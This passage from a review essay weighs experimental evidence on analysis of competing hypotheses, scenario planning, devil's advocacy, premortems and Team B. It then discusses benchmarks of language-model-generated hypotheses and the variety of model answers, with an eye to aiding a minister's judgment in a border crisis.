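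Both weaknesses matter in the tribe problem. Suppose an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe whenever it would be true of fewer than half the tribe's members. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie with five inconsistent facts each, and the Dengo have seven. Giving double marks to the least likely facts, those true of only 10% of a tribe, does not break the tie. So a careful user of ACH cannot single out the Conda, and puts the Dengo last although they are the second most likely. This may be why 20 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group ranked at least two tribes as equal, while only 3 of the 16 analysts in the comparison group who ranked all four tribes did so.

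An analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would still get the wrong answer, putting the Acanda ahead of the Conda by 36% to 33%. The researchers thus chose a problem that puts ACH at a disadvantage, and ACH might do better where every hypothesis starts out about equally likely. The counting rule cannot be the whole explanation either, since only five of the 25 trained analysts relied on inconsistencies alone. Nineteen of the others also counted evidence in favour, against their instructions.

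The ranking can also depend on how freely an analyst uses the double mark. Three analysts could agree that five items count mildly against an exercise and three items count more strongly against an attack. They would all give the exercise a score of 5. An analyst who doubles all three marks against the attack would score it 6 and prefer the exercise, one who doubles two would score it 5 and have a tie, and one who doubles none would score it 3 and prefer the attack.

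### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

To correct probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, the research team adjusted each analyst's four numbers to the nearest set that did. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each figure loses five points. This correction cut the average error across all fifty analysts from 0.23 to 0.15 and nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. Dividing each number by the analyst's total instead reduced the error slightly more, to 0.13.

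Averaging the corrected probabilities of all fifty analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Groups of only three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging. Giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities were more coherent did slightly worse than a plain average.

These steps take almost no effort, but the gains are less impressive than they look. When the team averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount, because averaging pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 0.13, as good as a typical analyst after correction. Ignoring the captive and copying the population shares would have produced an error of about 0.10, nearly as good as the average of all fifty. Still, the average did contain some information, because larger groups' averages came closer to the right order of the tribes,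 which did not happen with random numbers.

In another experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, tested correction and averaging, and compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Neither ACH nor the Bayesian method made people more accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) summarise the experiment in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, and report that participants' probabilities became less coherent after they used ACH. Averaged probabilities were also less accurate after people used ACH than before, and the gap widened as more people's judgments were averaged.

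One would expect this pattern if ACH led many people to make the same mistake, because averaging does not remove a shared error. Karvetski and colleagues found that ACH users tended to make one such mistake, treating two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. In the minister's case, two agencies might report that the neighbour has cancelled leave, and the staff might enter both reports in the matrix even though both come from the same intercepted message.

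### Confirmation bias

Heuer was less concerned with arithmetic than with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. There is slightly more evidence that ACH can help with this bias than with arithmetic.

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 employees of a research corporation sixty items of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible explanations were that the gun crew rammed the powder in too hard, that friction caused a spark, and that the gun captain planted a device. The evidence came in four rounds. The first two rounds favoured the ramming and gun captain explanations, and the later rounds contained most of the evidence against them. Half the participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the others did so only at the end.

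Participants gave more weight to evidence that fitted their current view, although their view did not affect whether they saw an item as confirming or disconfirming. ACH reduced this bias, but only among the twelve participants who had never worked as analysts. Only about half of those twelve used ACH while reading, so the result comes from very few people. Dhami and colleagues, discussing the version published in a journal in 2008, add that the experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with, and that ACH did not seem to make people more willing to change their minds.

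Later experiments found no such benefit. A British experiment from 2019 tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence staff, using a case adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Karvetski and Mandel note that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. But the groups were small, and the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In a test with 191 law students, some learned ACH and others only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect and gave similar estimates of guilt.

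It is also unclear how much analysts need the help. Cheikes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which US Army analysts tended to grow more confident in their initial hypothesis, whichever it was, although the incoming reports supported the two leading hypotheses equally. A more recent experiment with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets had more encouraging results. The researchers designed problems whose answers revealed how each person had weighed the evidence. About 19% relied only on evidence in favour of a hypothesis, 15% only on evidence against it, as ACH prescribes, and 66% balanced the two.

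The difference may come from how the evidence was presented. The Army analysts committed to a hypothesis and then received reports in batches, whereas the Dutch participants saw everything at once in a finished matrix and had no earlier choice to defend. The Dutch results also count against ACH's rule of judging hypotheses by the evidence against them. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of the people who weighed both supporting and contrary evidence changed their answer accordingly, compared with 33% of those who looked only at contrary evidence, though the latter group had just nine members.

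The layout of the matrix may matter too. In a related experiment, 161 university students and staff saw the same evidence in different formats. Most of those who saw the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, relied only on supporting evidence, as did most of those who read plain text. Most of those who saw the hypotheses in rows did not. People read along rows, so this format may make it easier to assess one hypothesis at a time.

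### How well the replies in defence of ACH hold up

The worksheets from the tribe experiment partly support the argument that ACH is worth using because it leaves a record others can check, even if it does not make analysts more accurate. Everyone in the ACH group drew a matrix, and 15 of the 25 tested how their conclusion would change if critical evidence were wrong, compared with only one person in the comparison group. But Dhami and colleagues found that only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, and that nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. A supervisor who checked one of those nine matrices would not be checking the reasoning behind the conclusion.

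However, the supervisor could spot the mismatch and send the work back. None of these experiments had a colleague review the matrices, so they don't show how many errors a reviewer would catch. Analysts also don't need training in ACH to leave a record, since 14 of the 25 people in the comparison group drew a similar matrix unprompted.

Critics of the tribe experiment can also object that real analysts have no truth serum and rarely receive exact percentages. To meet this objection, Karvetski and Mandel designed their own experiment, in which 227 Canadian graduates judged six cases of graffiti, each the work of either a gang member or a street artist. In each case, a background check indicated that one of these was "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants each named one or the other. The informants were graded for reliability and credibility on a scale that NATO uses.

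Before seeing the cases, the participants stated what probability each phrase and grade meant to them. The researchers could then calculate what each participant should conclude from those probabilities. For example, a participant might think that "likely" means 75%, that a poorly graded informant is right 55% of the time and that a top-graded one is right 95% of the time. If the background check suggests that the suspect is a street artist, the probability that he is one starts at 75%. It rises to 79% when the poorly graded informant agrees, then falls to 16% when the top-graded informant says the suspect is a gang member.

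The group using ACH came no closer to these figures than the group without it. Both groups were far too cautious. Their own numbers implied probabilities averaging 33 points from an even chance, but the probabilities they gave, after correction, averaged only 13 points from it. When the same case came up with the two labels swapped, the ACH users' estimates differed by an average of 22 points and the other group's by 18, a gap of borderline statistical significance. The ACH users also gave too much weight to weak evidence. An item they considered no better than a coin toss still affected their matrix scores about 30% as much as a perfectly reliable one.

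So vague evidence did not give ACH an advantage. But the participants were not analysts, and each case had only three items of evidence. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a simple problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one, but that does not follow if the matrix mainly helps people keep track of more evidence than they can remember. The Iowa experiment, the one in which ACH reduced bias, at least among novices, had sixty items. An experiment with many items and a known answer would better test whether the matrix helps in this way.

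Half a day may be too short to learn ACH, but the analysts' own organisation ran the course as part of its normal training, so the experiment at least tests ACH as analysts there learned it. Short training can also work. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts brief instruction in laying out and combining the information in a problem, and their probabilities became more coherent. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the proportion whose choices agreed with their own probabilities on all eight problems rose from 53% to 83%. Mandel tested the analysts immediately afterwards on similar problems, so the gain may not last or carry over to real work. These results weaken the objection that the ACH course was too short, but they do not show what months of practice would achieve. Getting analysts to practise may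 be difficult, since Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

### Ready-made lists of hypotheses

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers supplied the hypotheses. The analysts in Britain received four tribes, and 48 of the 50 wrote down all four. Participants in the Iowa experiment received three causes, and the people who judged the graffiti received two kinds of suspect. The experiments on the Iraq case and with the Dutch analysts also used two hypotheses each. Because the list was complete from the start, the experiments could test only how people chose among the hypotheses. They provide little evidence on whether a better list, from a colleague or a language model, would improve an analyst's judgment.

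Dhami and colleagues describe an exception, in which researchers counted the hypotheses 27 junior engineers came up with. Those who used ACH did not consistently produce more than those who used either of two other techniques. The sample was very small, and some people in the other groups already knew ACH and may have used it. In another small experiment, with 20 students, an extended version of ACH prompted users to state their premises and answer critical questions about their arguments. Students using this version searched more completely than those using ordinary ACH, but it is unclear whether they would also have been more accurate.

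The tribe experiment suggests a limit to how much a better list of hypotheses can help. Only about 35% of the analysts picked the right tribe from a complete list. If they chose equally badly on a real problem, a list with a 90% chance of including the right answer, instead of 80%, would raise their accuracy only from 28% to 31.5%.

Adding items could also distort the probabilities. The analysts estimated how likely the captive was to come from a friendly tribe and how likely to come from a hostile one. These two estimates added up to 95% in the ACH group and 98% in the comparison group, close to the correct 100%. When the same people judged the four tribes separately, the totals rose to 177% and 154%. If a language model expands the minister's three explanations into ten, the staff may overestimate many of them. They can divide each estimate by the total so that the probabilities add up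 to 100%, but they still have to work out which explanation deserves the most weight.

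## Experiments on scenario planning and red-team methods without AI

In the experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), participants nearly always started with a complete list of hypotheses to choose from. Experiments on scenarios and red-team methods are closer to what a language model does for an official, because participants read or invented possibilities they had not been considering. But most participants were students, and few of the experiments had a right answer to score them against. Researchers more often measured participants' confidence, the number of ideas they produced, or their own opinion of their decisions.

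### Scenarios and coherence

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are less sure of any of them. Foxes forecast better, partly because they learned more from surprises. Collins reports that after an unexpected outcome, foxes moved their beliefs by about 59% of the amount required under Bayes' rule, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

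Econlib (2006) notes that scenario exercises were an exception to the foxes' advantage. Consultants who sell these exercises ask clients to "imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would" and then to write full stories about what could lead to each one. Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. The stories made each future seem more likely, but the experts did not lower their estimates for the other futures to match, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Foxes were affected most. CXO Advisory's review of Tetlock's book describes this confusion as the danger of open-mindedness.

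Support theory predicts the inflated totals. The difference between the two groups also makes sense, because a hedgehog who is sure that Canada will hold together finds reasons to dismiss a story about secession, while a fox sees some merit in that story and in the next one.

Dividing such probabilities by their total would make them add up to 100%, but it would not undo the effect of the stories. Suppose the minister's staff give an exercise 60%, a show of force 25% and an attack 15%. After reading a vivid account of each, they say 65%, 40% and 35%, which adds up to 140%. Dividing by 1.4 gives about 46%, 29% and 25%, so the probability of an attack has still risen from 15% to 25% without any new evidence.

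People can learn to watch for this. The Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting programme that Tetlock helped lead, trained some of its forecasters in scenario development for less than an hour a year. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the lesson covered drivers and best and worst cases, and included a reminder that the probabilities of all options must add up to 100%. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) propose combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, although many scenario planners believe a future can only be judged plausible or implausible.

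### Scenarios and confidence

Two early experiments on confidence seem to contradict each other. In Schoemaker (1993), *Multiple Scenario Development*, MBA students chose strategic issues they knew and gave ranges for quantities such as profit margin or market share. Their ranges were wider after they had used scenarios. Schoemaker thought this happened because a detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely than it should, which offsets people's habit of giving ranges that are too narrow.

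Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast a quantity, such as Chicago's murder rate, over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

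*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) offers two possible reasons for the disagreement. Schoemaker's students were more familiar with their topics, and Schoemaker had no control group, so the ranges might have widened only because the students were answering a second time. The two experiments also measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek asked people how confident they were and, separately, for a range that should contain the true value. The number and type of scenarios did affect the ranges. People can feel more confident in a forecast because a story explains it and still accept that the true figure could be quite different.

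Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. An analyst who says that a neighbouring country has between 5,000 and 200,000 troops near the border will almost certainly be right, but a minister can do little with that estimate.

In the two experiments of *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw a scenario and its opposite made more extreme forecasts from the original scenario, and were more confident in them, than people who saw only the original. Planners often write a best case and a worst case so that each will temper the other, but a grim account of a border crisis may seem grimmer beside an optimistic one than it would alone.

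### Scenarios and accuracy

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, ran one of the few scenario experiments with a known right answer. Sixty-eight business students saw twenty weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets and forecast the next week's demand. The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. One group saw only the sales figures. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong terms.

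The students also estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast. The researchers used each estimate to calculate how much variation the student expected, measured as a standard deviation.

| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the forecast, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected variation, steadier products (true value 12.5) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
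| Expected variation, noisier products (true value 25) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 |

Scenarios made the forecasts about 40% less accurate and did not reliably reduce overconfidence. The students who read scenarios also made worse decisions about how much of each product to make. All three groups expected far too little variation and hardly noticed that some products were twice as noisy as others. Ordinary forecasting software, using the same sales figures, had an average error of 10.7 units.

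Goodwin and colleagues think the students used whichever scenario matched the latest figure. If sales had just risen, the best case seemed to explain why, so the students discounted the worst case and projected a random rise into the future. Something similar could happen at the border. If a report of new field hospitals arrived, the staff might turn to the scenario that ends in war and discount the peaceful one.

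However, no scenario could have improved these forecasts, because demand had no causes to discover. A scenario of the border crisis might describe a route to war, or a reason for the troop movement, that the staff had missed. The experiment shows that a balanced pair of stories can make people read too much into noise, but it doesn't measure how often that harm would outweigh the benefit of a useful story. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1987 study with a similar result, in which Schnaars and Topol gave forecasters optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios. The forecasters became more confident but no more accurate.

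### Scenarios and decisions

The results for decisions look better, but they rest on weaker measures. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear as gains rather than losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions. People who have just worked through several scenarios may well think they decided carefully, so this measure is close to user satisfaction.

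Phadnis and colleagues studied experts in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose infrastructure investments for the next thirty years. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics, and they knew the agency would use their advice. The researchers divided them at random among three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. In the afternoon everyone saw all the scenarios and the other groups' votes.

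At the workshop for an ocean port, the experts changed nearly 70% of their individual judgments, by altering the recommendation, their confidence in it, or both. Average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% before the exercise to 81.4% after it, because some experts became more confident and others less.

Changes after the morning session tended to follow the scenario, so the choice of scenario affected the experts' advice. When experts changed their judgment of an investment, they became more favourable in 63% of cases if their group had voted it useful and in 31% if their group had voted it wasteful. Experts changed 37% of the judgments they had been certain about beforehand, compared with 71% of all judgments.

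Part of the shift may have come from hearing colleagues argue for and against the investments. Each expert's own vote also counted towards whether the group called an investment useful, so an expert who warmed to a new rail line would have helped to classify it as useful. The researchers could not include a group that spent the day discussing the investments without scenarios, because the agencies needed everyone's advice.

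At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for thirteen types of infrastructure, before and after a day of discussion about uncertainty. The strategies ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to only setting money aside, the most flexible. Support for specific projects fell from 65% of recommendations to 50%, while support for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to about 34%. The questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, so after that discussion the experts may have guessed which answer was expected. Flexibility also has drawbacks. For example, a minister who holds a brigade in reserve keeps more options open but may lose the first days of a war. Nobody will know for decades whether the experts' second choices were better than their first.

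### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled the laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. Participants who received an expert's recommendation and a critique of it did better than those who received only the recommendation. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which somebody builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Valacich and Schwenk later gave a more favourable summary of the research in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, writing that both methods improve group performance.

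A critic therefore seems better than none, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters if the critic believes the criticism. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups, the third argued for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had programmed all the arguments, and the dissenter used identical words in both versions. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

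*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for the view they already held. The UK Ministry of Defence has a similar fear that a challenge nobody takes seriously will leave people more attached to the plan.

Nemeth and colleagues then ran another experiment comparing a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. One advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, another privately disagreed with it, and the third had not revealed a view. The researchers counted and rated the solutions people came up with, and found that the sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates.

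Even when the advocate agreed with the assigned position and the group knew it, the group got less from the argument once the advocate was also playing a part, so something about the assignment itself weakened the challenge. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. Nemeth also holds that a dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

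These experiments measured thoughts and solutions rather than final choices, and a group can produce many good ideas and still choose badly. The finding is also hard to apply. A minister can appoint a devil's advocate, but sincere dissent depends on someone already disagreeing and being willing to say so.

### Premortems

The 30% gain that Klein cited for premortems was in the number of reasons people gave, although his wording ("correctly identify") implies a gain in accuracy. Collins points out that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who did the 1989 research, did not assess the quality of the reasons. If a staff officer lists thirteen ways a brigade could fail instead of ten, the extra three might include a serious risk, such as a vulnerable bridge, or they might all be trivial.

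In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu in one of five ways and measured their confidence in it. By Collins's account, a premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons only. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The confidence ratings alone don't show whether the students had trusted a poor plan too much, which would make the drop an improvement, or whether their solutions worked well enough to justify the recovery.

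*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups, but a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

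The best evidence that premortems find important risks comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to roughly twenty teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risk its managers had overlooked. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were more likely to find what the real managers had missed. The experiment compared the teams' coverage of risks with what happened in a real project, though it used only one case.

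Finding a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. In their premortems, the teams listed an average of about 18 reasons for failure and nearly as many remedies. One of their main worries was that the games were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, report four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made participants less confident, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. But it also led them to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than the others to improve their results. Participants were protecting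 their own reputations. An officer who reviews somebody else's plan has less reason to do so, but staff who wrote the plan themselves might find it easier to blame its failure on the neighbour's cunning than on a flaw in their timetable.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA, then under George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the same secret evidence on Soviet strategic forces as its own analysts. The panel on Soviet objectives, now known as Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It accused the agency's analysts of mirroring, or assuming that Soviet leaders wanted stability as they themselves did. The panel argued that those leaders wanted superiority and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

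That was a fair question, and defenders of the exercise still credit the panel with taking Soviet military doctrine seriously. But later evidence undercut its more specific claims. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. Weapons can be hidden, as Heuer's example of India's nuclear test shows, but analysts who count both the presence and the absence of evidence in favour of a threat cannot find out that they are wrong.

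An internal review in 1989 found that the CIA's own estimates from those years had also repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. If the official estimate was already too high, a higher alternative could only move readers further from the truth. The organisers had chosen panel members known for a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions, and set up no panel to argue that the agency was too pessimistic.

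The members of Team B were sincere dissenters, the kind Nemeth found most effective at stimulating thought. Their sincerity may have made the CIA's analysts think harder, but the numbers were still wrong. A single episode cannot show how often outside teams improve an estimate, and nobody knows what the agency would have written without Team B.

### What the results predict for AI-written alternatives

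Some of these benefits should remain when people only read the alternative. In several of the experiments that Schwenk pooled, participants just read a critique of the expert's plan. If a model's critique is as good, it should help an official more than the plan alone would. Reading whole scenarios looks less promising. Participants in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment became more confident after reading them, and Goodwin's students became less accurate. A best case and a worst case from a model could therefore make the minister's staff more confident and more inclined to extrapolate from the latest report. People wrote all the texts in these experiments, so both predictions assume that readers treat a model's text in much the same way.

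Premortems may depend more on participants building the alternative themselves. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins attributed the drop in confidence to assuming that the plan has certainly failed and concentrating on the reasons. A staff officer who reads a model's list of reasons can skip both steps. None of the premortem experiments described here had a group that only read other people's reasons, so they do not test whether reading works as well. Researchers could have one group of officers write their own list, another read a model's, and a third write first and then read. They could then compare how confident each group is and how many of the plan's known flaws it finds.

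A premortem also brings out what people know but have kept to themselves, like the slow software in Klein's example. A model's output could not include such information unless someone had supplied it, and a staff that already has twenty AI-written objections may see less need to ask its quietest member.

Building scenarios has its own risks. Tetlock's experts worked through theirs in detail and ended up with incoherent probabilities. His exercises did not compare building a scenario with reading one, so they don't show whether reading would do less harm. The foxes' results suggest that officials who take every scenario seriously will be the most vulnerable to a long list from a model. Researchers could test this prediction directly by measuring how open-minded officials are, then asking them for probabilities before and after they read a model's list.

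Nemeth's results suggest that a model told to argue against the brigade's plan would prompt fewer new ideas than a colleague who sincerely opposes it, and might even lead the staff to rehearse their reasons for supporting it. Everyone knows that the model, like a devil's advocate, is objecting because someone told it to. But people may distrust a colleague who plays a part because they suspect a game or a hidden motive, and a model might strike them as more impartial. The human experiments cannot separate these possibilities, but Nemeth's compensation case could do so with little change. Its arguments were already identical and preprogrammed, so researchers could attribute the same words to a convinced colleague, an assigned colleague or a language model.

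## Tests of the hypotheses and scenarios that AI models write

The predictions about AI-written critiques and scenarios rest on the assumption that a language model writes them about as well as people do. Researchers can test this without a decision maker by having models write hypotheses or scenarios and then judging the text. These tests mostly measure coverage. They show what a model could add to an official's list, but not whether the official would then choose better from it.

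### Hypotheses from incomplete evidence

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a test of 988 cases in which a model must suggest hypotheses without seeing anyone's conclusion. Of these, 625 come from research papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science. The other 363 concern company finances, computer failures, and industrial and transport accidents. None concerns foreign policy, but an accident investigator, like the minister, starts from scattered facts that fit several explanations.

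The source documents already contain the experts' conclusions, so the language model GPT-5.4 first rewrote the documents to remove them. For an accident report, it kept the timeline, instrument readings, maintenance records and alarms, and removed the official finding on the cause. It also extracted the hypotheses in each document, with the evidence for them, into a reference set that the competing models did not see. Another AI agent checked that the rewritten case did not reveal the answer but still contained enough evidence to support it. If a case failed, GPT-5.4 rewrote it again. Human experts examined 60 of the finished cases and approved 92%.

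Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4, then wrote their own hypotheses, one for each research case and as many as they liked for the others. Another language model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the sets for each case in pairs. It considered how well the hypotheses fitted the facts, how insightful they were and how good the supporting evidence was. For longer lists, it also considered how broad, distinct and useful the hypotheses were. Because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first, it judged every pair in both orders. A verdict of "significantly better" counted as a full win, "better" as 0.75 of a win and a tie as 0.5. The two results were averaged, so a set judged "significantly better" in one order and "better" in the other received 0.875.

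The researchers turned the results into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength. Leaving ties aside,

P(A beats B) = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A competitor with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 2 in 60% of comparisons. In the published ratings, every competitor starts at 1500.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 came first and second, with ratings of 1654 and 1653, and GPT-5.4 came third with 1631. The reference sets, entered anonymously, came fourth with 1591, ahead of the other twelve models. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher than the reference sets in the accident cases, but eight models did in social science.

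The position of the reference sets depends heavily on the method of judging:

| Method | Rank of the reference sets among 16 competitors |
|---|---|
| Paired comparison by Seed 2.0 Pro | 4th |
| Paired comparison by a second AI judge | 7th |
| Separate scores from 1 to 5 for each set, by Seed 2.0 Pro | 1st |

The separate scores distinguish less well between competitors because almost all are above 4, but a move from fourth to first under the same judge makes it doubtful that the best models outdo the experts. Human experts in three of the six fields also made 1,500 paired comparisons, and their overall ranking closely matched the AI judge's. But the published expert rankings cover only the models, so they don't show whether experts would prefer a model's hypotheses to the reference set. GPT-5.4 also extracted the reference sets from finished documents, and experts who had listed hypotheses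 while a case was still open might have written something quite different.

The judge also never checks which hypotheses are true. Suppose two models generate explanations for the troop movement. One list has five ingenious, well-supported explanations that are all wrong, and the other has three dull ones that include the true one. The judge could reasonably prefer the first list, although only the second would help the minister. Zhong and colleagues relied on comparisons partly because the reference set may omit a sound hypothesis. For the accident cases, however, one could also measure coverage directly by counting how often a model's list includes the cause that the investigators found.

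Even that count would probably overstate the models' ability. Investigators write their reports after they have learned what matters, so a report on a failed valve is likely to contain a lot about valves even with its conclusion removed. The models would also not have to allow for deliberate deception when explaining a chemical plant accident, as they would with the minister's neighbour.

### Analytic techniques and discarded hypotheses

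The models also attempted the cases with a library of twelve structured analytic techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and structured brainstorming. Each model could choose several techniques and feed the results of one into the next. The effect on average ratings ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nine of the fifteen models gained, six of them by less than ten points.

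These averages combine investigative and research cases, where the results differed. With the techniques, 12 of the 15 models rated higher in the accident investigations, while 13 rated lower in biomedicine. Claude Opus 4.6's rating fell by 9 to 18 points in each of the three investigative fields and by 75 to 129 in each research field. The difference may arise because the research cases asked for only one hypothesis, so models had to discard the others that brainstorming and ACH produced.

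In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues describe a related problem they call "candidate compression". In some of the records they inspected, a model had worked out several plausible explanations but left most of them out of its final answer. They do not report how often this happened, and they present it only as a possible cause of the lower ratings. It would matter a good deal to the minister's staff, who normally see only the final answer. A model might list a show of force while brainstorming, drop it during the ACH step because one item of evidence seems not to fit, and give the staff only "exercise" and "attack". The staff could guard against this by asking for every hypothesis the model considered, with its reasons for dropping any it rejected.

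The results for accident cases look better than those of the human experiments on ACH, which seldom improved accuracy. But the accident results measure an AI judge's preferences, so the techniques may have made the lists look more thorough without making them more likely to include the correct explanation.

### How much the answers vary

Ten explanations broaden a list only if they differ from one another. In an early test of whether a chatbot could help judge such differences, Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the texts of five existing scenarios. Climate researchers use these well-known scenarios to describe the world up to 2100. An analytical method had already given each pair a distance, from 2.2 for the most similar to 5.6 for the least. ChatGPT correctly identified the closest pair. The scenario it picked as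 most different from the rest came a very close second under the analytical method.

The exercise took less than fifteen minutes, but the model may have seen the scenarios and discussions of them in its training data. Carlsen also points out that most human-written scenarios about sustainable development fall into just six familiar types, so scenarios written by people can lack variety too.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how varied models' answers are. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then used these to score the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 meaning the same. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity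 exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers to the same request were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models were asked to write a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

A reanalysis found that the sameness is real but smaller than these figures suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity score of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. About 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with settings meant to increase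 variety. A high similarity score therefore doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea.

These scores also cannot replace the correlation between errors in the formula for correlated sources, because two answers can be worded alike and be wrong in different ways, or share a mistake that they express differently.

Counting distinct ideas is more useful for thinking about coverage. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for new metaphors about time, and 80% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. The answers contained 37 different comparisons in all. Only 132 answers offered several metaphors, but 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those answers. This suggests that an official should ask for ten explanations in one reply rather than ask ten times for the best one.

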